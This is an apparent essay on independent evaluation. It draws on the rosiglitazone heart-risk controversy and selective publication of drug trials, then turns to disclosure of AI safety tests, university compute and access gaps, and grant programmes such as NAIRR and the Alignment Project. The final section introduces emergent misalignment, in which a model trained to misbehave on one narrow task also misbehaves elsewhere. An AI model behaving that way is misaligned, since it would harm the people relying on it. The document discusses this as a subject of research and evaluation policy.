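The outsiders were Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic, an American academic hospital. For *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (2007), they screened 116 trials and found 48 that had compared rosiglitazone with another treatment or a placebo for more than 24 weeks. They excluded six trials that had no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths, which left 42 trials with about 28,000 patients. Twenty-six of the 42 were unpublished trials from GSK's register.

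They combined the trials in a meta-analysis, which compares treatments within each trial and then averages the results, giving more weight to trials with more information. They measured the drug's effect with the odds ratio, which is the odds of a heart attack with the drug divided by the odds without it. The odds are the number of patients who had a heart attack divided by the number who did not. A ratio above 1 means heart attacks were more common with the drug.

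The ratio was 1.43 for heart attacks (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98) and 1.64 for cardiovascular deaths (0.98 to 2.74). The evidence on deaths was weaker because the interval included 1.

About 0.6% of patients in these trials had a heart attack, according to NEJM Clinician. If 6 in 1,000 patients would have had one without rosiglitazone, a ratio of 1.43 implies about 8.6 in 1,000 with it, with an interval of 6.2 to 11.8. An additional 2.6 per 1,000 is a small risk for one patient, but it would mean 2,600 more heart attacks per million people taking the drug.

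The raw totals appear to contradict this result, with 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone (0.55%) and 72 among 12,283 others (0.59%). Such totals can mislead when trials differ in both their risk and the share of their patients who take the drug. Suppose that in some short trials, 6 of 2,000 patients on a drug have heart attacks, compared with 2 of 1,000 on other treatments. In a longer trial, 15 of 1,000 on the drug have them, compared with 20 of 2,000 on other treatments. The risk is 1.5 times as high with the drug in both the short trials and the longer one, yet the totals are 21 of 3,000 with the drug and 22 of 3,000 without it. A meta-analysis therefore compares patients only within the same trial.

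### Objections to the analysis

Nissen and Wolski acknowledged serious weaknesses in their analysis. The trials were not designed to study heart attacks, and most had no central panel checking the diagnoses. They had only summary data, so they could not tell when a heart attack had happened or whether the patient had later died of it. There were so few heart attacks that reclassifying a handful could have changed the result.

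The choice of method also mattered. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, warn that when events are rare, reasonable methods can give substantially different answers. Nissen and Wolski left out trials in which nobody had a heart attack, and critics objected that this discarded evidence of safety. A common way to include such trials is to add 0.5 to every count, but this can create a spurious effect. If a trial has no heart attacks among 200 patients on the drug and none among 100 others, the corrected odds ratio is (0.5 ÷ 200.5) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 100.5), or about 0.5, as if the drug had halved the risk. Each such trial gets little weight, but there were many of them. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that the increase in heart attacks lost its statistical significance under other corrections, although the various meta-analyses all gave estimates in the direction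 of harm.

A later data set shows how limited the evidence was. *Bayesian Random-Effects Meta-Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* (2026) describes 54 rosiglitazone trials whose results the FDA received in 2010. In 15 of the trials, no patient had a major cardiovascular event, and in 21 others, only one group had any. In about two-thirds of the trials, patients in the comparison group were more likely to drop out than those taking rosiglitazone. If nobody followed them afterwards, some of their heart attacks would have gone unrecorded, which would make rosiglitazone look worse than it was.

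### GSK's response

GSK saw the analysis before it was published because a peer reviewer who also consulted for the company leaked the manuscript to it in early May 2007. Moynihan, drawing on documents from a US Senate investigation, reports that a GSK statistician looked for flaws and found no statistical reason to disregard the findings. The company's head of research wrote that Nissen, the FDA and GSK had all reached comparable conclusions. When the analysis appeared later that month, GSK publicly said that it strongly disagreed and that the evidence was incomplete.

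The company also arranged to publish interim results from RECORD. Seven of the eight authors were paid consultants to GSK and the eighth was an employee. They wrote in their draft that RECORD contradicted Nissen and Wolski, but the journal's editors considered the two results completely compatible and made them change the claim. GSK said it had sought the interim results urgently to learn more about the risk to patients, and it rejected the Senate report as unbalanced.

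### RECORD and the regulators

RECORD randomly assigned 4,447 patients to rosiglitazone plus one standard diabetes drug, or to two standard drugs. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives the final results after an average of five and a half years. The hazard ratio for cardiovascular death or hospitalisation was a reassuring 0.99 (confidence interval 0.85–1.16). For heart attacks it was 1.14 (0.80–1.63), which was consistent with both no increase and the 43% increase that Nissen and Wolski had reported.

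On 23 September 2010 the European Medicines Agency (2010) recommended suspending rosiglitazone, after two new studies had added to concerns about its safety. The agency concluded that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks and that no further restriction would reduce the risks enough. The same day, the FDA kept the drug on sale, but only for patients who could not control their diabetes with other medicines.

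The FDA also ordered an independent re-examination of RECORD. Experts at the Duke Clinical Research Institute reclassified the outcomes and confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. According to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013), the FDA announced in November 2013 that it would lift the main restrictions because RECORD did not confirm the increase in heart attacks reported in 2007. The FDA ended the remaining special requirements in December 2015.

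The re-examination answered the concern that GSK's investigators had misclassified heart attacks. But the trial recorded few heart attacks, so the re-examination gave the FDA less reason for confidence than the agency's announcement suggests. European regulators had already decided to keep the drug suspended unless the company could identify a group of patients who would benefit.

### What the patient records added

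Nissen and Wolski had asked GSK to give its full data to an outside academic centre. In 2013 the company opened a website where researchers could request individual patient records. For *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020) obtained records for 33 eligible trials with 21,156 patients.

They could compare the records from 29 trials with the summaries that earlier researchers had used. In 26 of these trials, the records showed more heart attacks than the summaries, and in five they showed fewer cardiovascular deaths. The odds ratios for these trials were still broadly similar with either source, so the missing heart attacks had not greatly distorted the comparison between treatments.

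The estimates for heart attacks still depended on the method. All are odds ratios except the RECORD figure, which is a hazard ratio.

| Source | Data and method | Ratio for heart attacks (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski | Summaries of 42 trials | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) |
| RECORD | One trial designed to study the heart | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) |
| Wallach and colleagues | Patient records, with Nissen and Wolski's method | 1.30 (1.02–1.67) |
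| Wallach and colleagues | Patient records, with their preferred method | 1.17 (0.92–1.51) |
| Wallach and colleagues | Patient records plus summaries of other trials, with their preferred method | 1.09 (0.88–1.35) |

Wallach and colleagues preferred a different method because the older one works poorly when a trial's groups differ greatly in size, as they often did here. The estimate fell further when they added trials for which they had only summaries. Many of those trials were small and poorly documented. Investigators may also have enrolled healthier patients after the 2007 alarm.

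The evidence on heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, was much stronger. The patient records gave an odds ratio of 1.54 (1.14–2.09), and the result held up with every method. For a combined outcome of heart attack, heart failure or death, the ratio was 1.33 (1.09–1.61), and heart failure probably explains part of that increase. Regulators had warned about heart failure from the start, but the public dispute was mainly about heart attacks.

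Nissen and Wolski therefore probably overstated the risk of heart attacks, and there may have been no increase. Their error, if it was one, probably did little harm, because patients could switch to a similar drug, pioglitazone. Wallach and colleagues cite a review of 16 observational studies that found more heart attacks, heart failure and deaths with rosiglitazone than with pioglitazone. A false alarm could do much more harm if the drug had no good substitute.

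### Sponsorship and missing trials

Rosiglitazone is one case, but researchers have found similar problems across medicine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. The review combined 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, and found that industry-sponsored trials more often had results and conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product.

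Newer trials show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. These figures do not prove that sponsors distorted the results, because companies may pay for the whole trial when a drug already looks promising, and favourable trials may attract more citations.

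Antidepressants provide more direct evidence, because researchers could compare what companies published with what they had given the FDA. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues used the agency's files on 12 drugs to identify 74 trials. The FDA judged that 38 had shown a benefit, and the companies published all but one of those, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the results of 23 of the 74 trials were unpublished, so 22 of the 36 less favourable trials were missing from the journals.

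Someone reading only the journals would therefore have found 51 trials, of which the FDA considered 37, or 73%, positive. Across all the trials, the true share was 51%. Some of the published articles also reported their analyses selectively. With the FDA's data, the estimated benefit was 10% to 41% smaller, depending on the drug. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) compared newer drugs with these older ones and found that the bias had shrunk but not disappeared.

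Registration makes it harder to hide an unfavourable trial, because outsiders know the trial exists and can ask for the results. Sharing patient records also lets outsiders check how the company counted the outcomes. By 2020 the website that GSK had started offered data from more than 1,500 trials by over a dozen companies, and Yale University ran a similar service for Johnson & Johnson and others. Independent committees decide who gets the data. Applicants have to state their questions and methods in advance, which makes it harder to search the data until they find something alarming. But open access is still rare, and only five of the 409 recent trials made their data directly available to others.

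### What outside evaluation depended on

Without compulsory disclosure, Nissen and Wolski would have had at most 16 of their 42 trials. A duty to disclose also needs enforcement. In 2012 GSK agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion in a US case covering several drugs, partly for failing to give the FDA safety data on rosiglitazone.

GSK and the FDA both knew of the possible risk by 2006, but disclosure to the regulator did not start a public debate. That took independent analysts, who published the risk in a form that doctors noticed. Their independence was a matter of degree, since Nissen received research funding from several drug companies, including Takeda, which made pioglitazone, although he gave his consulting fees to charity. Moynihan cites a review of articles about rosiglitazone in which authors with a favourable view of its safety were more than three times as likely to have financial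 ties to drug companies as those with an unfavourable view.

Regulators, unlike academics, could take the drug off the market and force GSK to let Duke re-examine RECORD. In 2008 the FDA also told companies developing diabetes drugs to rule out an increase of more than 80% in major cardiovascular events before approval. If the data could not rule out an increase of 30%, the agency might require another trial after approval. In 2015 one of these trials unexpectedly showed that a newer class of drugs, the SGLT2 inhibitors, helped with heart failure, as AJMC's *Deeper Dive Into Rosiglitazone Data Reveals Link to CV Risk* describes.

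A regulator with the power to act can still struggle to decide. In 2007, an FDA oversight board voted 8 to 7 to keep rosiglitazone on sale. Critics, including one of the agency's safety officials, argued that the people who approved a drug should not also decide whether to withdraw it.

### A suggestion for alignment research

The rosiglitazone case suggests that outside evaluators of AI models need the full record of a developer's tests, including unpublished ones, more than they need large resources. Two researchers working from a set of summaries raised a serious question about a drug that GSK had spent years testing. For an AI model, the record would list every safety test, with the model version, settings and result. Evaluators, including any who work inside the company, would also need the model's raw outputs to check how the developer had scored them.

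Suppose a developer tests 20 ways of making a model more honest. None of them works, but each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an improvement. The chance that at least one method appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the developer publishes only the apparent success, outsiders would have to repeat the experiment to discover the mistake, whereas seeing all 20 results would give them good reason to doubt that success before using any compute.

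A developer could test the suggestion on models with faults that its staff have planted or already found. It would also include some models with no known faults, so that the organisers could count false alarms. For each model, one outside team would get the full test record and a small amount of compute, while another would get only the published results and ten times as much compute. The suggestion is wrong if the teams with more compute find more of the faults without raising more false alarms. A third team could get summaries of all the tests but no raw outputs, to show how much the raw outputs help.

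The trials in GSK's register gave reason to suspect that rosiglitazone raised the risk of heart attacks, but they couldn't settle whether it did. Even the RECORD trial, with thousands of patients, left the answer uncertain. Similarly, AI evaluators with access to all of a developer's test results would sometimes still need the developer or a regulator to pay for a new test.

Disclosure would also be harder to enforce in AI. A drug trial involves hospitals, ethics boards and patients, so many people outside the company know about it, but one employee can test a model in an afternoon and delete the result. A developer that has to disclose every test might run fewer, unless a regulator or customer requires a minimum set. Logging all tests automatically would make selective reporting harder, but outsiders would need a way to confirm that the log was complete.

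## The compute gap, and two programmes that give outside researchers compute and money

Nissen and Wolski could raise doubts about rosiglitazone with little more than GSK's trial summaries. Alignment researchers often also need to run or retrain models, and most universities lack the compute to do this with the largest ones. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot in the US and the Alignment Project in the UK try to help. How much these programmes can change which work suits universities depends on what outside researchers lack and how much of it money can buy.

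### Hardware in universities and companies

Researchers train and run AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. In a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more in the cloud (Allen and Taufer, 2026, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*). A few universities have far more. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) lists three that announced large purchases of H100s, then the best GPU on the market.

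*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much compute five American companies were using at the end of 2025. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations as an H100 counts as 2.3.

| Organisation | Date | H100s or equivalent | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | Purchase announced 2024 | 300 | |
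| Harvard | Purchase announced 2023 | 384 | |
| University of Texas at Austin | Purchase announced 2024 | 600 | |
| SpaceXAI | End of 2025 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | End of 2025 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Google DeepMind | End of 2025 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| OpenAI | End of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |

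The companies also use these chips to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute, or about 870,000 H100-equivalents, for research and training in 2025. That is about 1,450 times what Texas bought. The university may have bought more since, but no university's budget grew as fast as OpenAI's compute, which increased about 17-fold in two years.

Companies also produce most of the models that other researchers pay attention to. Klyman and colleagues report that industry produced 51 notable models in 2023 and academia 15. According to Allen and Taufer, industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from academia.

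These totals overstate the gap in alignment research. Anthropic says safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that gives 5% of its compute to safety research, 50% to making models more capable and 45% to customers. The 5% is an assumption, but if Anthropic gave that share, its safety researchers would have about 60,000 H100-equivalents, still 100 times the Texas purchase.

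For most academics, the immediate obstacle to getting compute is their budget. Outsiders with money can rent chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Academics who cannot train a large model can study an open-weight model, one whose weights its developer has released. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far these models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a common capability index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days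 behind.

The lag grows while a researcher works. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Someone who started a six-month project on it that day and never switched models would finish about eight months behind.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer one in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4–6 months on those with public questions but 8–10 months on those with private ones. Developers may have tuned their models, deliberately or not, to the public questions, so the private benchmarks are probably the safer guide. These indexes indicate when an open-weight model becomes capable enough to show a behaviour that depends on capability, but they don't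 measure alignment.

A model that is free to download can also be too large to use. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 1,100 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading the model takes 14 H100s, and retraining it takes more. The typical academic with four GPUs would have to rent hardware or choose a smaller model, which adds to the lag.

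### AI systems as research staff

AI companies now use their models to do research, as well as studying them. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed tracking this use in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. The figure was under 1% in February. To count as leading a task, Claude must do most of it from general instructions while people supervise.

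IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. Staff sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI had done the work, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. Because both are Claude models, they may make the same mistakes, so the true figure could be quite different. The rise from under 1% in six months is harder to explain as a grading error, if the method stayed the same.

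Academics can pay to use released models in the same way. But a company's own researchers can use a new model before its release, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Companies also have far more compute to run copies of a model. A gap in compute therefore becomes a gap in research labour, which universities used to have in abundance.

### Adding compute and access to the economic model

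In the economic model of research stages, a university has the advantage in early work because its scientists accept lower pay in return for freedom. The model assumes that universities and companies are equally well equipped. The version below drops that assumption. It is only an illustration and is not part of the original model.

Let c be the extra compute cost that the university bears, for instance because it rents small amounts at retail prices. Let k, between 0 and 1, be the fraction of its chance of success that remains when its access to models is worse than the company's. The other symbols keep their meanings: p is the chance that practical work succeeds, N the value of success, a the chance that a scientist prefers such work, z the cost of unwelcome work and w the university wage. The expected payoffs are:

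company = pN − w − (1 − a)z

university = akpN − w − c

The company is better when:

pN(1 − ak) > (1 − a)z − c

In the earlier example, a = 0.6, p = 0.5, z = 10 and w = 2, and success in the first stage was worth 14. The company's payoff was 1.0 and the university's was 2.2. The table shows how the university's payoff changes.

| | No extra compute cost (c = 0) | Extra compute cost (c = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
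| Full access (k = 1) | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Weak access (k = 0.5) | 0.1 | −1.4 |

Either handicap alone makes the company the better choice, so a university with both needs both removed to match the company's 1.0. A grant that eliminates c leaves the university at 0.1, and an arrangement that restores full access leaves it at 0.7.

Access also becomes more valuable as the value of success rises. Raising k from 0.5 to 1 adds 2.1 when success is worth 14, and 6 when it is worth 40. A grant that covers c adds 1.5 in both cases.

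A grant mostly moves the cost from the university to the funder. The total falls only if the funder can get compute more cheaply, for example by buying in bulk or using chips that would otherwise sit idle. A funder that counts the full cost therefore needs another reason to choose the university. One reason is that scientists who are free to choose their own projects sometimes open new lines of research. In the earlier example, this raised the university's payoff by 0.8, from 0.7 to 1.5, which put it above the company's again. Another reason is independence, which the model still leaves out.

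AI labour favours the company, which does not have to pay its wage premium of (1 − a)z, here 4, for work that AI does. If AI did 26% of the work and the other costs stayed the same, the premium would fall to 2.96 and the company's payoff would rise to 2.04, almost level with the university's 2.2. The numbers are invented, so the near tie is accidental, but the shift towards the company would occur with other numbers too, unless universities can use equally good AI systems to cut their own costs.

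### The NAIRR pilot

The NAIRR pilot gives American researchers and teachers access to computing for AI. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it, and other federal agencies and private companies contribute resources. The pilot serves AI research and education in general, so alignment projects compete with work on crops, proteins and many other subjects.

In its first two and a half years, the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states, according to Allen and Taufer. That is about 360 a year, but the number of research projects is lower because the count includes teaching. The count also doesn't show how much compute each recipient got. A hundred teams with enough compute to retrain a trillion-parameter model could do work that they can't do now, but 900 small allocations might mostly go to experiments that a team could run more slowly on its own four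 GPUs. Judging the pilot's value to alignment would require a list of findings that the teams could not have made without it.

From 2014 to 2023, the American universities with the most research activity supplied about 71% of the users of older national computing programmes and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Their researchers may have had more projects that needed it. But Allen and Taufer note that applying takes staff time, which poorer universities have less of. In 2025 the NSF made about 20% fewer new grants than the year before, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%, so a typical applicant now writes more proposals for each grant.

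The pilot is about to become permanent. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre is working out how the permanent version will run. It could borrow ideas from ACCESS, the NSF's existing scheme for allocating research computing, which approves small requests quickly and sends large ones to competitive review. Quick approval matters more in AI than in most fields because models change so fast.

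### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project funds alignment research specifically. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with about £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined later. By 20 February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

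More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so about 7% of applicants succeeded. That is much lower than the NSF's 19%, but applicants wasted less effort than the rate suggests because most wrote only a short expression of interest. Of those invited to write a full proposal, 59% won a grant.

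Reviewers judged first-stage applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability to deliver. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* promised each shortlisted team a sponsor from the institute, who would help improve the proposal over four weeks and then take no part in the decision. Having a sponsor should help newcomers to alignment, who may have a good idea but not know what the field has already tried.

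Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the full £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average was £450,000 per project. For-profit applicants could receive venture capital instead of a grant. The UK government also announced up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* names Anthropic as a second source of compute. Some recipients can get API credits, which pay for using a company's model over the internet.

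The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists the conditions. Projects should normally last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if the institute funds them directly. The funders pay monthly in arrears once a team has reported on its milestones, so a university has to cover the costs first. They pay for postdoctoral researchers and students, but not for a full four-year PhD or for equipment meant to outlast the project. Recipients own what they invent and give the project a free worldwide licence to use it. These terms are lighter than DuPont's for products made with its mice, because the project does not ask for a share of the revenue.

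The institute describes three of the winners, whose projects need very different amounts of compute. Economists including Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, which is mostly theoretical work. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training procedure whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model a training run will produce. They plan to test it at a meaningful scale, for which a university group would need outside compute.

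The institute announced these awards less than ten months ago, and some projects can run for two years, so it is too early to judge them by their results. The 41 shortlisted projects that did not receive awards would then make a useful comparison. If many of them went ahead with other money, the grants made less difference than the funded projects alone would suggest.

### What the grants can pay for

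How far a grant goes depends on the experiment. The table below assumes that an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent. The experiment sizes are also assumptions, chosen to cover the range an alignment researcher might want to run.

| Experiment | GPU-hours | Compute cost | Time on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain a small open-weight model 40 times, using 8 GPUs for 5 hours each time | 1,600 | $4,800 | 17 days |
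| Retrain a trillion-parameter open-weight model 10 times, using 128 GPUs for a day each time | 30,720 | About $92,000 | The model does not fit |
| Train a large model from scratch, using 10,000 GPUs for 30 days | 7.2 million | $21.6 million | About 205 years |

At the exchange rate Transformer used, the smallest Alignment Project grant is worth about $67,000 and the largest about $1.3 million. The smallest grant would pay for the first experiment many times over, but not for the second. The largest would pay for the second, but would cover only about 6% of the third. The project's whole £27 million ($36 million) would pay for the third experiment once. Even that is modest by company standards. Klyman and colleagues put the cost of compute for Gemini Ultra, a 2023 Google model, at almost $200 million. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's research chips supplied as many GPU-hours in half an hour as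 a £1 million grant would buy.

The grants are therefore well suited to retraining open-weight models but of little use for testing a method on frontier models. They help most with experiments of the second kind, which cost too much for an ordinary academic budget but almost nothing by a company's standards.

For cheaper experiments, salaries cost more than compute. According to Klyman and colleagues, the average American computer science professor earned $113,000 a year, more than 20 times the compute cost of the first experiment. AI researchers at companies such as Meta received $335,000 in total compensation. The average Alignment Project grant of about $600,000 would cover more than five years of a professor's time but less than two years of a company researcher's, before overheads.

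That threefold difference matches the wages in the economic model's example and is far larger than the 20–30% premium that Stern found among biology PhDs. But Stern compared offers made to the same people, while these figures cover different people and compare salary with total compensation. Much of the difference probably reflects competition for scarce skills rather than payment for lost freedom. If so, it threatens universities more than it helps them. By 2020 nearly 70% of new AI PhDs were going into industry, up from about half of those who chose between academia and industry in 2011.

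Other grant programmes offer similar sums. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund awards £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to the institute's *Grants* page. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, expected to spend about $40 million in five months on one call for technical research, slightly more than the Alignment Project's total. Its grants started with quick awards of API credits.

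A university also needs to know whether another grant will follow before it can hire and keep engineers. In February the UK AI Security Institute said that applications for a second round would open in the summer. It now says on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The NIH's trial money mostly went to standing networks and centres rather than single projects, and alignment has few such networks or centres.

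### Whether company money steers the research

OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS are also backers. Under the application guidance, each funder may score proposals by its own criteria. A company could therefore favour work that helps its products, or avoid paying for work likely to embarrass it, without outsiders noticing.

The published awards show little sign of this. They cover mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as machine learning, and the three described above have no obvious tie to one company's product. But the institute chose those three to show the range, and a list of winners doesn't show which proposals a company scored down. The funders also decide case by case whether to restrict publication. RECOVERY kept drug companies out of the analysis and the decision to publish. The Alignment Project could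 do the same by pooling company money and leaving scoring and publication to people the companies don't control. If not, it could publish how each funder's scores differed from the panel's.

The government also influences which topics researchers choose. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* acknowledges that many of its research questions concern scalable oversight and debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge. It invites other proposals and says the institute wants to develop other areas in as much detail. Academics who need money may still write what they think the funder wants, as Allen and Taufer observe of research funding generally. Several funders with different preferences would protect the variety of research better than a single funder that promises to be neutral.

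### Whether the money arrives too late

Applications closed on 10 September 2025. The institute planned to notify applicants in November and announced the awards in February 2026. This is quick for a public research grant but slow compared with how fast the models change. Raschka's figures imply that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached Ergo's level by early June 2026 and that Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's by early September. By December, Fable 5.2 was in the lead. If a six-month study of the best public model had begun in June, it would have ended two versions later.

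The delay does the most harm to studies of how one particular model behaves. It matters less for theory, for methods that apply to many models, and for tests of whether a finding holds from one model to the next, which become more informative when a new model is released. Funders can reduce the harm by offering credits that work for whichever model is current, so that a two-year project isn't tied to an old one, and by making small, fast awards, such as Open Philanthropy's, for questions that will be out of date in six months.

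### What grants leave out

No grant includes permission to examine an internal model. API credits do not provide a closed model's weights, its training data or earlier versions saved during training. In the economic model, the funders have reduced c but left k almost unchanged.

Outsiders with unusually good access may still be restricted in what they can publish. The nonprofit evaluator METR had such access when it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on points they cannot check,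 and more funding for METR would not have changed this.

Companies that help fund the Alignment Project could contribute access as well as money. For example, they could share saved versions of a retired model, which outsiders cannot buy and which would reveal less about current methods than the latest model would.

### Where the costs fall in drugs and in AI

*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, gives a rough breakdown of spending on a drug that costs $1 billion to develop. About $335 million goes to trials in people, $330 million to candidates that fail, $225 million to preclinical work, and $100 million to developing the manufacturing process and making the drug. The essay estimates that safety and quality account for 50–90% of the total, while AI developers spend over 95% on training and only a few percent on safety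 testing.

The percentages are less comparable than they look. The essay treats training as a kind of manufacturing, but training also determines what the product is, much as compound design does for a drug. Epoch AI's earlier work found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. The drug figure for quality assurance also includes tests of whether a drug works, while the AI figure leaves out similar tests of capability.

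The essay is right about when the largest costs come, though, and this matters for universities. A company can make enough of a drug for a trial fairly cheaply, but then has to spend hundreds of millions of dollars testing it in people. A frontier model is very expensive to make, but outsiders can then test it for much less.

To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 100,000 attempts at some task, evaluators need about 300,000 attempts without a failure. A model that failed at a rate of 1 in 100,000 would get through that many only about 5% of the time. A drug trial with the same precision would need about 300,000 patients. If each attempt by the model costs 10 cents, the test costs about $30,000, less than half of the smallest Alignment Project grant.

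Such a test is cheap only if a computer can run and grade it. The essay applies the same statistics to teams of people trying to misuse a model. To be equally confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 teams would succeed, a developer would need about 3,000 attempts. At $1 million per team, that comes to $3 billion, which the essay puts at 100 times the cost of a phase 3 trial. An automated test also has to resemble real use. If the model behaves differently in a contrived task, 300,000 clean results are weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

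Universities can therefore afford to run many tests on a finished frontier model, but not to build one. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) similarly argue that universities should stop trying to compete at the frontier and focus on judging the quality of research and keeping it reproducible. They also warn that closed models are becoming harder for universities to question or reproduce. For a university that took their advice, $30,000 and permission to test an unreleased model could be more useful than $1 million of compute without that permission.

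## Emergent misalignment: a discovery made outside the frontier companies

Universities can afford to test frontier models and retrain smaller ones, but alignment researchers disagree about how much academics have contributed to their field. Emergent misalignment is a useful case for judging that contribution. It occurs when a model trained to behave badly at one narrow task also behaves badly at unrelated tasks. A nonprofit working with academics discovered it in 2025, and universities and AI companies have both studied it since.

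### The dispute over academic contributions

In 2020 Gavin Leech, a PhD student, argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that common estimates of the field's size were too low. They included only people working deliberately on alignment at nonprofits, a few university centres and the safety teams of companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. Leech wanted to add academics whose work on other problems might help, for instance by making models more transparent or harder to fool.

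Leech started from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, then estimated what share of their work was useful for alignment:

useful share = L × (C × O + S)

Here C is the share of academic AI work that makes systems more capable, and O is the part of that work that also makes current systems safer. S is the share aimed directly at the safety of current systems. L is the fraction of all this safety work that will still help with far more advanced AI. Leech then assumed that the useful work was 80% less effective than deliberate alignment research.

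Nobody knows these values, so I have invented some for illustration. Suppose C is 80%, O is 5%, S is 2% and L is 10%. The useful share is then 0.6%, or 540 of 90,000 academics, and after the discount they achieve as much as 108 deliberate alignment researchers. That would match the roughly 110 researchers in a 2019 review that Leech cites. With a discount of 98%, the same 540 academics would achieve only as much as 11. Leech was confident that academics had made a notable contribution, but not in any particular figure.

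A commenter named Buck replied that the discount should be much larger, because alignment probably needs people who focus on it, and credited deliberate alignment work with about 70% of the total value. Buck also pointed out that Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades but judged two pieces of deliberate work from a single year more significant.

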